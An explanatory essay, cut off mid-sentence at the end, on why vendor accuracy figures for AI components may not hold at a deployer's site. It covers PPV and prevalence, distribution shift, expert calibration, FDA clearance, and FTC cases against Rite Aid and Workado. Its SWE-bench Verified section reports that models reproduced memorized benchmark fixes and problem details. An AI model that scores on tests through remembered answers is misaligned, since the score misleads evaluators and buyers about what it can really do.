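# Trusting expert and vendor AI components without independent verification

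## What a vendor's accuracy figure says and leaves unknown

An AI component is an AI model or product that an organisation uses as one part of a larger system or work process. Examples include a program that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, the face-matching software behind a police search, and the object detector in a car. The vendor is the organisation that builds or supplies the component, and the deployer is the one that uses it and bears the consequences. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, makes nearly the same distinction between a "provider", who develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer", who uses it under its own authority. Often the deployer's main evidence that a component works is a number from the vendor. That number can be of limited help even when the vendor reports it honestly, because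 it describes how the component performed on somebody else's cases.

This position is common among hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025, based on survey answers from 2,203 hospitals. Of those using AI, 88% had tools from a third-party developer and 75% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds patient files. About half (51%) reported tools they had developed themselves, though Richwine and colleagues suspect that most of these are commercial models the hospital has modified. The survey's definition of AI also included older risk scores that involve no machine learning. Hospitals with at least one of the sixteen uses on the survey's list reported about nine on average, so they have many vendor figures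 to check or take on trust.

In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored it after installation, according to Healthcare Dive's report on a federal brief. Fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models, according to the brief itself, from the US health-technology office ASTP (2025).

### What the figure is about

Workado, an American software company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In a 2025 complaint, the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, cited independent tests that found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, about as good as tossing a coin. The FTC alleges that the detector's model was trained or tuned only for academic writing. The detector could still have scored 98% on academic papers, but that figure would have badly misled a buyer who wanted to screen blog posts.

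An accuracy figure applies only to the cases, outcome definition (the rule that decides what counts as a true case), threshold and surrounding system used to produce it. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) borrow the term "estimand", the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, from clinical trials. They ask anyone who tests a predictive model to write down the prediction task and its ground truth, the model, the performance measures, the clinical context, the patient population and the technical requirements. They reviewed 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to test a clinical model on outside data, and found that only 55.6% specified what kind of move to a new setting they were testing.

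### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

Most components of this kind give each case a score and flag it when the score passes a set threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, with the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had cancer and 296 had benign tumours. The usual measures are all calculated from these four counts.

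| Measure | What it is | ADNEX at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of true cases among everything the component looks at | 434 of 894 (49%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of true cases that the component flags | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged | 296 of 460 (64%) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flags that are true cases | 414 of 578 (72%) |
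| Accuracy | Share of all cases it classifies correctly | 710 of 894 (79%) |

A vendor could truthfully put 95%, 79%, 72% or 64% on the brochure.

Choosing the threshold is a value judgement. Setting it at 10% means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one on a real cancer. When researchers asked clinicians in different countries where to set it, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the vendor can't judge for the deployer.

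AUROC, a popular measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a component can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless in practice. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change its AUROC, but no woman's score could then reach the 10% threshold, so the model would miss every cancer. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found a few marketed devices with a high AUROC but a very low sensitivity or specificity.

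Researchers disagree somewhat about how serious AUROC's limitations are. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* calls it insufficient for rare outcomes, partly because it does not convey PPV. Van Calster and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism that AUROC was never meant to measure usefulness and is not misleading about what it does measure. Both positions give a deployer reason to ask for the AUROC and then for the model's performance at the decision threshold.

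Even an agreed threshold can correspond to different risks in different places. There were 23% more cancers among the 894 women than ADNEX had predicted, so a score of 10% meant a risk somewhat above 10%. When Van Calster and colleagues rescaled the scores to fit this population, sensitivity at the same threshold rose and specificity and PPV fell, although the ranking of the women did not change.

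### Why the same component can be right half the time or one time in twelve

Sensitivity and specificity start from the truth about a case and ask what the component did. The nurse or police officer who receives a flag is in the opposite position. They know what the component did and want the truth, which is what PPV is about, and PPV depends on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

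The top line is the share of all cases that are true and flagged. The bottom line adds the false alarms.

Take an invented component with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 cases of which 100 are true, a prevalence of 10%. It flags 90 of the 100 true cases. It also flags 10% of the 900 others, which is another 90. Half of its 180 flags are right, so the PPV is 50%. Now move it to a place where only 10 cases in 1,000 are true. It flags 9 of those, and 99 of the remaining 990. Nine flags out of 108 are right, a PPV of about 8%. Nothing about the component has changed, and in both places its accuracy is 90%. (At 1% prevalence a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy as a headline number when true cases are rare.)

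*Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip* describes a real example, a model that looks for a rare heart disease in ultrasound video. Its specificity was 96.2% and its sensitivity around 90% in both the training data and a second dataset that the developers used for tuning. Its positive predictive value was 96.8% in the training data, a figure a vendor could truthfully quote in a brochure, but 24.0% in the second dataset, where 1% of patients had the disease.

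People are bad at adjusting for prevalence in their heads. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems that stated sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and asked for the positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct). Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants got it wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The sample is small and the physicians came from two German hospitals, but the result agrees with about forty years of similar findings. A deployer who reads "90% sensitivity" as "90% of flags are right" is making a common mistake.

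The formula makes the simplifying assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* allows this only where the reference standard is the same and the settings and populations are similar. A clinic with fewer true cases often also has milder or earlier ones, which may be harder to detect.

### Four assumptions for carrying a figure to a new place

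A deployer who relies on a vendor's figure is assuming four things, usually without writing any of them down:

1. The deployer's cases are similar to the cases in the vendor's test.
2. The deployer and the vendor use the same outcome definition.
3. The threshold suits the deployer's costs and the deployer's prevalence.
4. The component gets the same inputs, and has the same connections to the system around it, as it had in the test.

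The assumption people think of first is that a model will be used on data similar to the data its makers trained or tested it on. Any difference between the two is called distribution shift.

Outcome definitions get less attention, but they vary considerably. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. A model's accuracy on the other 48 depends on whose labels are treated as correct. The same paper cites a review of 27 studies of delirium models, in which the methods of deciding who had delirium ranged from structured questionnaires to reading the charts afterwards, and the recorded rate of delirium varied widely as a result. Timing is also part of the definition. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using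 Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* notes that a model predicting delirium within the next 12 hours may get a higher AUROC than one predicting it at admission, partly because it uses measurements from just before the onset. The admission model could still be more useful, since it gives staff time to act.

A component's accuracy can vary with its inputs. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* gives test results by make of scanner for a lung-imaging product on the Japanese market. Sensitivity for lung nodules stayed between 65% and 69%, but false alarms per patient ranged from 1.3 on Canon machines to 2.9 on Siemens machines. The scanner may not be the cause, since the patients on each make may have differed too, but a hospital that saw only the overall average of about 1.8 would have had no warning of the difference. A component can also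 meet its own specification and still fail because of how somebody connected it to the rest of the system, which is an integration failure.

A vendor's accuracy figure may come from testing something other than the product on sale. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) examines a typical line of reasoning about AI for lawyers. A base model does well on a benchmark, so a research tool built on it should do well, so a lawyer's memo should be good once the lawyer has reviewed the tool's output. Each step may be supported by a sound study and the conclusion can still be wrong, because the first study measured answers to benchmark questions and the conclusion is about reviewed memos. Reynolds argues that two results can be combined only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence covers the differences. Some vendors of legal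 research tools advertised their products as free of hallucination (invented content) based only on how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Van Calster and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that nobody can ever call a prediction model "validated" outright, because populations and measurements differ between places and keep changing. They also say that good results from tens of varied sites would be important and reassuring, but not a guarantee. It seems right to treat a vendor's figure the same way, as evidence whose weight depends on how many of the four assumptions the deployer can confirm.

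Public documents often omit basic accuracy figures and details of how a device was tested. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. Only 24.0% of the summaries reported sensitivity, and 6.2% reported positive predictive value. The number of test sites was missing from 81.6%, and 95.5% gave no demographic information about the people in the test. These gaps don't show that the devices perform badly, but vendors may hold more data than they publish, so buyers have reason to ask for it before buying.

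### Verifying an output and validating a component

Engineers have long distinguished verification from validation. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), following an engineering standard, defines verification as establishing that a product conforms to its requirements, and validation as establishing that it solves the right problem and satisfies "intended use and user needs". With AI components, "verify" can also have the everyday meaning of checking whether one particular output is correct, as when a radiologist looks again at a flagged scan. A hospital that measures sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) over several hundred of its own scans is validating the component for a particular use.

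Validating a component and verifying its individual flags are not substitutes for each other. A hospital might validate a component with a PPV of 50% and reasonably decide to use it, but half of its flags would still be wrong, so somebody has to verify each one. Verifying every flag will eventually give the hospital a good estimate of PPV but not of sensitivity, because nobody is checking the cases the component didn't flag. Checking only the women ADNEX flagged would have found none of the 20 cancers it missed.

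"Independent" means something different in each case. For a single output, US law has a useful standard. It exempts certain software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the software is meant to let the clinician "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and not rely primarily on it (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The reviewer needs a way to reach the answer without relying on the component's conclusion. A clinician can do this by rereading the patient's test results, but probably not by finding the software's explanation plausible.

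Whether a check of a whole component is independent depends on who does the testing and what they use. The National Academies describe independence as the checking team's freedom to work without interference, and NASA's software handbook divides it into technical, managerial and cost independence. The handbook supports the use of outsiders by citing the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, where people with new tools and a new point of view found serious software problems well into operations, after the agency's best engineers had been over the code. For AI components, the data matter too. A check is independent if its errors do not come from the same data, people or incentives as the component's errors. A vendor's test on cases it held back from training falls short of this if the cases come from the same hospitals, the labels come from the same experts, and the vendor's sales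 depend on the result. A deployer's own test can also fall short, for example if staff decide which cases were "true" after seeing which ones the component flagged.

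## Why an expert's or a vendor's assurance may not hold in a new setting

Suppose a vendor's engineer tells a hospital that a component will work well there, although it has never run at that hospital. The hospital should count this as evidence. But the engineer has only seen the component perform on the vendor's data, so the assurance is much better evidence of how it performs on that data than of how it will perform on the hospital's patients.

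### When expert judgement is reliable

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments that showed errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both concluded that skilled intuition depends on an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and on learning those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

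Nurses in neonatal intensive care have reliable cues and timely feedback to learn from. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Long-range political forecasting, by contrast, offers few valid cues, and feedback arrives years late. Highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

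An expert's confidence is weak evidence that these conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together, regardless of its quality. For example, a consultant may be reassured that a vendor's brochure, white paper and slides agree, even though all three report the same test.

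People can also be skilled at one task but not at a related one, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and neither they nor their clients can easily tell where the skill ends.

An engineer who is good at building models may not be good at predicting how they will perform at a new site. When building a model, the engineer can test each change, often within hours, and after a few hundred rounds may well have a reliable feel for what raises the score. Feedback on predictions about new sites is slow and patchy. With a hospital model, it can take months to establish what happened to the patients, often nobody compares the outcomes with the model's flags, and the vendor hears mainly from customers who complain. These predictions also depend on facts about the site that an engineer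 could know the model thoroughly and still not know, such as which scanner the technicians use, when nurses enter test results, and how often doctors order the blood test that the model relies on. A vendor that has measured its component at forty hospitals is much better placed to make such predictions, but the deployer should then ask for the forty results rather than an opinion based on them.

A deployer's own specialists may understand the setting but not the component. An eminent radiologist, for example, knows the disease and the hospital but may have no experience of how a particular component fails.

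In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) give an example of a sound result that does not settle whether a model should be used at a new site. In a 2016 study, a model detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina with high sensitivity and specificity. They consider that claim well founded because the disease leaves visible signs and ophthalmologists supplied the reference answers. But the claim is only about reading photographs. Whether the model should guide referrals at a particular clinic also depends on the clinic's patients and the quality of its photographs.

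### Testing the experts

Experts tend to be too sure of their estimates even within their own fields. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analysed 6,761 estimates that 526 experts made of quantities with known true values. Each estimate included a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. Far too many true values landed at or beyond the ends of the ranges. In one study, 20 experts on ice sheets each answered 16 questions, and at least 128 of their 320 ranges missed the true value, compared with about 32 expected from well-calibrated experts.

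Roger Cooke's remedy, which he calls the Classical Model, is to test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. Analysts write about ten test questions from the experts' field, to which they know the answers (or soon will) and the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The accuracy score measures how far the expert is from that pattern:

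accuracy score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2n · I(s, p)), where I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Here n is the number of test questions, p is the ideal pattern (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), s is the pattern the expert produced, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by luck. Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the true values all fall inside the ranges, five on each side of the middle estimates. That expert scores 0.55. An expert with two true values below the ranges, two above, and the other six split evenly around the middle estimates scores 0.10. The analysts multiply this calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and weight each expert's answers to the questions that matter by the product.

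*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested Cooke's method of weighting experts by their performance on test questions, using data from 49 studies. It set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the weighted panel on the rest. That panel beat one with equal weights in 42 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges; on accuracy alone, equal weighting did slightly better (0.54 against 0.43). The differences between experts were also far too large to be luck. Cooke invented the method and helped write the evaluation, so this isn't an independent check, but the data are public.

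Two of the findings are useful even to a deployer who never runs a formal panel. First, reputation is a poor way to choose an expert. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. Second, ranges are more useful than best guesses. When 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, their middle estimates averaged 533. The true number was 200, and combining the experts' full ranges, even with equal weights, gave a middle estimate close to it. Asking more people for a best guess may not solve the problem. Cooke (2026) found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that some guesses are so extreme that averages may never converge.

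A deployer could ask a vendor's expert to predict a range for the component's positive predictive value at two or three hospitals where somebody has already measured it but the expert hasn't seen the result. If the measured values fall outside those ranges, the expert's prediction for a new hospital deserves little weight. This check is most useful before the deployer has any data. Once it can test the component on a few hundred of its own cases, the measurement is better than anybody's estimate.

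### How an honest figure can mislead

A vendor's published figure also depends on the choice of test sites, performance measure and outcome definition. Often several options are defensible, and a company that needs sales has a reason to prefer the one that makes its product look best, perhaps without noticing.

A vendor can overstate a component's performance just by choosing which test site to report. If a component catches 80% of true cases everywhere, and the vendor tests it at ten hospitals with 50 true cases each, the best of the ten results will be about 88% on average, by luck alone. The vendor can call that hospital its "reference site" and quote its result accurately, but a new hospital should still expect the component to catch about 80%.

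A device's trial results may not hold for kinds of patients the trial left out. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined 34 registered trials of AI devices, 32 of them sponsored by industry. About two thirds took place only in the United States, and nearly three quarters had fewer than 500 participants. Among the heart-device trials, 42% excluded pregnant women. There can be good reasons for that, but a hospital that uses such a device on pregnant women is relying on results that don't cover them. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit, which is easier to measure than the benefit itself.

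A model may accurately predict an outcome that differs from the one the buyer cares about. Mukundan and colleagues describe a hiring model that predicts how long people stay in a job. An employer who reads a low score as a sign of laziness goes beyond the evidence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The best-known example in medicine is sepsis prediction, where a vendor and a hospital may count different patients as cases.

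### SWE-bench Verified

A test can also lose its value when its answers leak. A well-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experienced engineers had screened 1,699 candidate problems. AI companies then widely quoted their scores on it when launching models.

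OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave faulty tests as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Others checked for features nobody had asked for. These roughly 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and even a perfect programmer might fail them. By then the best reported score was 80.9%, close to the 84% that remains without them.

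The second reason was that models had seen some of the problems and answers in training. OpenAI had one model question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Google's model did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for at least one referred to details from the software's release notes.

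The answers could leak without anyone cheating, because the benchmark's problems came from public code, which AI companies train on. Leaked answers raise a score while bad tests lower it, and OpenAI did not estimate the net effect, so a buyer can't correct an old score by subtracting a few points. A company choosing a coding assistant for its private software has a further reason for caution, because the models have probably never seen that software and will have no remembered answers to draw on. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, an independent research group that tests models, now carries the label "Flawed".

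### What FDA clearance establishes

Medical components come with an official assurance as well as the vendor's. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the older product may itself have had little clinical testing, so a gap in the evidence can carry over from one product to the next. Two other routes, De Novo for new kinds of device and premarket approval for high-risk ones, do require direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

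FDA clearance means that the agency has reviewed the company's case that its device is equivalent to an earlier one for a stated use, and some testing usually supports that case. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of devices in that specialty reported a test on existing patient data, 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial, and 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device. But according to *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools for measuring deposits in heart arteries, clearance doesn't certify that a device benefits patients or that two current devices would give comparable measurements. It also doesn't show how a device will perform on a hospital's own scanners.

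Abulibdeh and colleagues reported in August 2026 that only 3 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been evaluated for patient-centred outcomes. They included every AI device on the FDA's public list and in a radiology college's catalogue up to December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and manufacturer names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also looked for publications linked to the trial registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages for the devices. They found 34 devices with a registered trial, 12 with posted results and 12 with a peer-reviewed paper. Three trials met their definition of patient-centred, which required the main endpoint to be something like death, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to function.

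The true number is probably higher than three. Some summaries were not available in full, and a company may begin a trial after clearance, too late for the summary to mention it. The method also wasn't designed to find unregistered studies. The study didn't compare AI devices with other medical devices, so the figure can't show that AI devices are unusually poorly tested. The other 1,354 devices may also help patients. But even if the search missed nine trials out of ten, about 98% of devices would still lack this kind of evidence, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a cleared device comes with it.

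### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from two vendors without even a vendor's assurance to rely on. The software compared everyone who entered certain stores with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest". When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave.

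The FTC (2023) alleged that Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy. In the contract, the vendor offered "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how often the alerts were wrong. When it changed vendors, it again sought no test results. The second vendor warned in its alerts that a match was only "PROBABLE" and advised discretion.

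Rite Aid would also have struggled to learn the error rate later. Its first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. The second system could record this, but over about eight months employees recorded no outcome for roughly two thirds of alerts. The data still contained strong warning signs. In that period, the software produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had added the person to the watchlist. One photograph from a store in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 alerts in under three months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and every outcome they recorded was a bad match.

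According to the FTC, Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false facial recognition match. In another case, employees called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". People tend to accept automated suggestions. Rite Aid had not trained its staff to compare faces, and the alerts generally left out the software's confidence score.

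VentureBeat reported that the FTC banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The company replied that it had used the technology in a small group of stores and had stopped more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The complaint contains one side's allegations, but the contract terms it quotes are fairly damning because the vendor would not stand behind its product's accuracy. That is important information for a buyer, and Rite Aid could have read those terms before installing any cameras.

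### What a deployer can reasonably take on trust

Deployers have to accept some of what specialists tell them, because they could never install anything if they had to measure everything first. Vendors also usually know more about their components than buyers do. Rite Aid would have done better to trust its first vendor more about photo quality. The vendor called it "extremely important", but according to the FTC, Rite Aid kept adding blurry and badly lit pictures to the watchlist.

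Sometimes only the vendor has the necessary data. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give the example of Waymo's driverless taxis. Public crash reports don't include how far each company's cars have driven, so they can't be used to compare companies' crash rates. An analysis of 7.14 million driverless miles could compare Waymo's crashes with human drivers' because the company's mileage was available. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result. Lin and colleagues take this as a reason to ask for open methods and outside replication where possible, but not to dismiss the result.

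The deployer's instincts may be no better than the vendor's figures. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. This suggests that a doctor's feeling that a component "seems off", or "seems fine" after a week's use, is also weak evidence, particularly since the doctor may never hear about the cases it missed. The review doesn't show that any particular component will work at a new site.

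Kahneman and Klein also observed that weather forecasters and engineers, who have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for their mistakes, tend to decline questions outside their competence. It is therefore a good sign when a vendor's expert is willing to admit not knowing how a component would perform in a new setting. For each claim the vendor makes, a deployer can ask whether the vendor has had a chance to find out if it was wrong.

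| The vendor's claim | Has the vendor had a chance to learn the truth? | Take it on trust? |
|---|---|---|
| The component needs inputs of a certain quality or format | Yes, while building and testing it | Yes |
| It had 90% sensitivity in a particular test | Yes | Usually, if the vendor describes the cases, outcome definition and threshold |
| The product on sale is the version in that test | Yes | Only if the vendor will put it in the contract |
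| It will have similar sensitivity at the deployer's site | Only if someone has measured it at similar sites | No |
| Most of its flags will be right | No, because this depends on the deployer's prevalence | No |
| It will improve results for patients or customers | Rarely, and only through a trial | No |

It also matters how much harm a mistake would do, and to whom. A shop that uses a component to sort its own product photographs can accept a vendor's word on almost everything, because staff will notice the errors and fix them easily. Rite Aid's errors affected customers, who had no way of knowing the software was there.

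## How training data can differ from the place of use

A deployer whose cases differ from the vendor's can measure a different accuracy even if the component works exactly as it did in the vendor's test. The deployer can correct for some of these differences with simple arithmetic, but can't detect others until someone determines the correct answers for the deployer's own cases.

### Three kinds of shift

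Let x stand for an input, such as an email, and y for the truth about it, such as whether it is spam. The vendor's test cases come from a distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and truth. The component's expected error is an average over that distribution:

expected error = Σ p(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

Here f(x) is the component's output, and L is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The deployer's expected error has the same formula, except that the distribution q(x, y) replaces p(x, y).

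Each distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

In the first pair of factors, p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. In the second pair, p(y) is the prevalence, and p(x | y) describes what true cases and non-cases look like. The three kinds of shift that researchers name most often each change one factor and leave the other in its pair unchanged. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for measuring such shifts, defines all three and gives the medical examples below. The email examples extend a case from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009), in which a spam filter trained on one group of users is given to a new user.

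| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Email example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y \| x) | The new user gets more invoices and fewer newsletters | The patients are older, or doctors order different blood tests |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x \| y) | The new user gets far more spam, but it looks like everyone else's | A disease becomes more common in winter |
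| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | p(x) | The new user gets the same mail but is a pharmacist, and wants the messages about cheap drugs | A new treatment changes how a disease progresses |

Label shift is the situation in which the earlier formula for PPV works, because sensitivity and specificity depend only on p(x | y). The component's scores need the same correction. In odds (the chance that a case is true divided by the chance that it isn't), the rule is:

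new odds = old odds × (odds of a true case at the deployer's site / odds of a true case in the vendor's data)

In the earlier example, prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, so the odds of a true case fell from 1/9 to 1/99. The odds that a flag was right fell by the same factor, from 1 to 1/11, which again gives a PPV of about 8%.

In practice, the three kinds of difference usually occur together. A clinic with older patients probably has more disease, and its doctors may also record the disease differently. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call the danger "silent failures", because the component keeps producing scores that look the same as before.

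### What reweighting can predict

A component might read 95% of typed forms correctly and 70% of handwritten ones. In the vendor's test, 80% of the forms are typed, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At the deployer's site, only 30% are typed, and accuracy falls to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%. This drop is pure covariate shift, because the mix of forms changed while the component's accuracy on each type stayed the same.

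Now suppose the deployer's staff also use their own handwritten abbreviations, so the same marks mean something different than in the training data, which is called concept shift. If this lowers accuracy on handwritten forms to 55%, overall accuracy becomes 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 55% = 67%.

The deployer could have predicted the fall to 77.5% before installing the component by reweighting the vendor's test results. Reweighting multiplies each result by q(x)/p(x), the share of that kind of input at the new site divided by its share in the vendor's test. Typed forms get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and handwritten ones 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. In a vendor test of 1,000 forms, the component would have read 760 of the 800 typed forms and 140 of the 200 handwritten ones correctly. The reweighted total is 760 × 0.375 + 140 × 3.5 = 775 out of 1,000, or 77.5%.

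This calculation needs only the vendor's results for each type of case and a count of how many cases of each type the deployer has. Nobody has to establish the correct reading of any local form. Deployers have good reason to ask vendors for results broken down by type of case, because the overall 90% isn't enough to do the calculation.

However, reweighting would still predict 77.5% when the true figure was 67%. It changes how much each vendor result counts but not the results themselves, and the vendor's handwritten forms did not use the deployer's abbreviations. Someone would have to check the component's readings of some local handwritten forms to discover the extra drop.

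Reweighting also fails where the vendor's data contain no cases like some of the deployer's. Suppose 20% of the deployer's forms are phone photographs, 30% are typed and 50% are handwritten, and the vendor tested no photographs. Then p(x), the share of photographs in the vendor's data, is zero, and calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. The typed and handwritten forms contribute 63.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the photographs could add from 0 to 20, so the total is between 63.5% and 83.5%. Having a few similar cases helps only a little. If the vendor had tested only ten handwritten forms, one more mistake among them would have lowered the prediction for the original site by seven points.

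### Workado's text detector

The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (August 2025) alleges this kind of gap in Workado's detector of AI-written text. Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. It claimed on its website that the detector was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and other programs, and that it had learned from "blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more".

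Workado got the model for free from the internet. Two Norwegian students had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

The advertised figure was about right for academic text. The students' web page (Sivesind and Winje, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*) gives this version an accuracy of 98.2% on abstracts. But the students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy on that text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text. When the FTC announced the case, it gave this second figure, the model's sensitivity, as the detector's accuracy, rounded to 53%. If both numbers come from one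 test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human writing. Its main weakness would then have been missing AI text, which is still a serious fault in a product that people bought to find out whether their own text would pass as human.

The FTC alleges that Workado did not test its detector on the kind of text its customers submitted. Workado was in effect a deployer that advertised the developers' figure for one use as if it applied to another, although the developers had published a much lower figure for something closer to the real use. The same students had also released detectors trained on Wikipedia introductions and on a mixture of Wikipedia and abstracts. The FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep.

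### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new place. They call the place where the training data came from the source (S) and the new place the target (T). For a classifier h:

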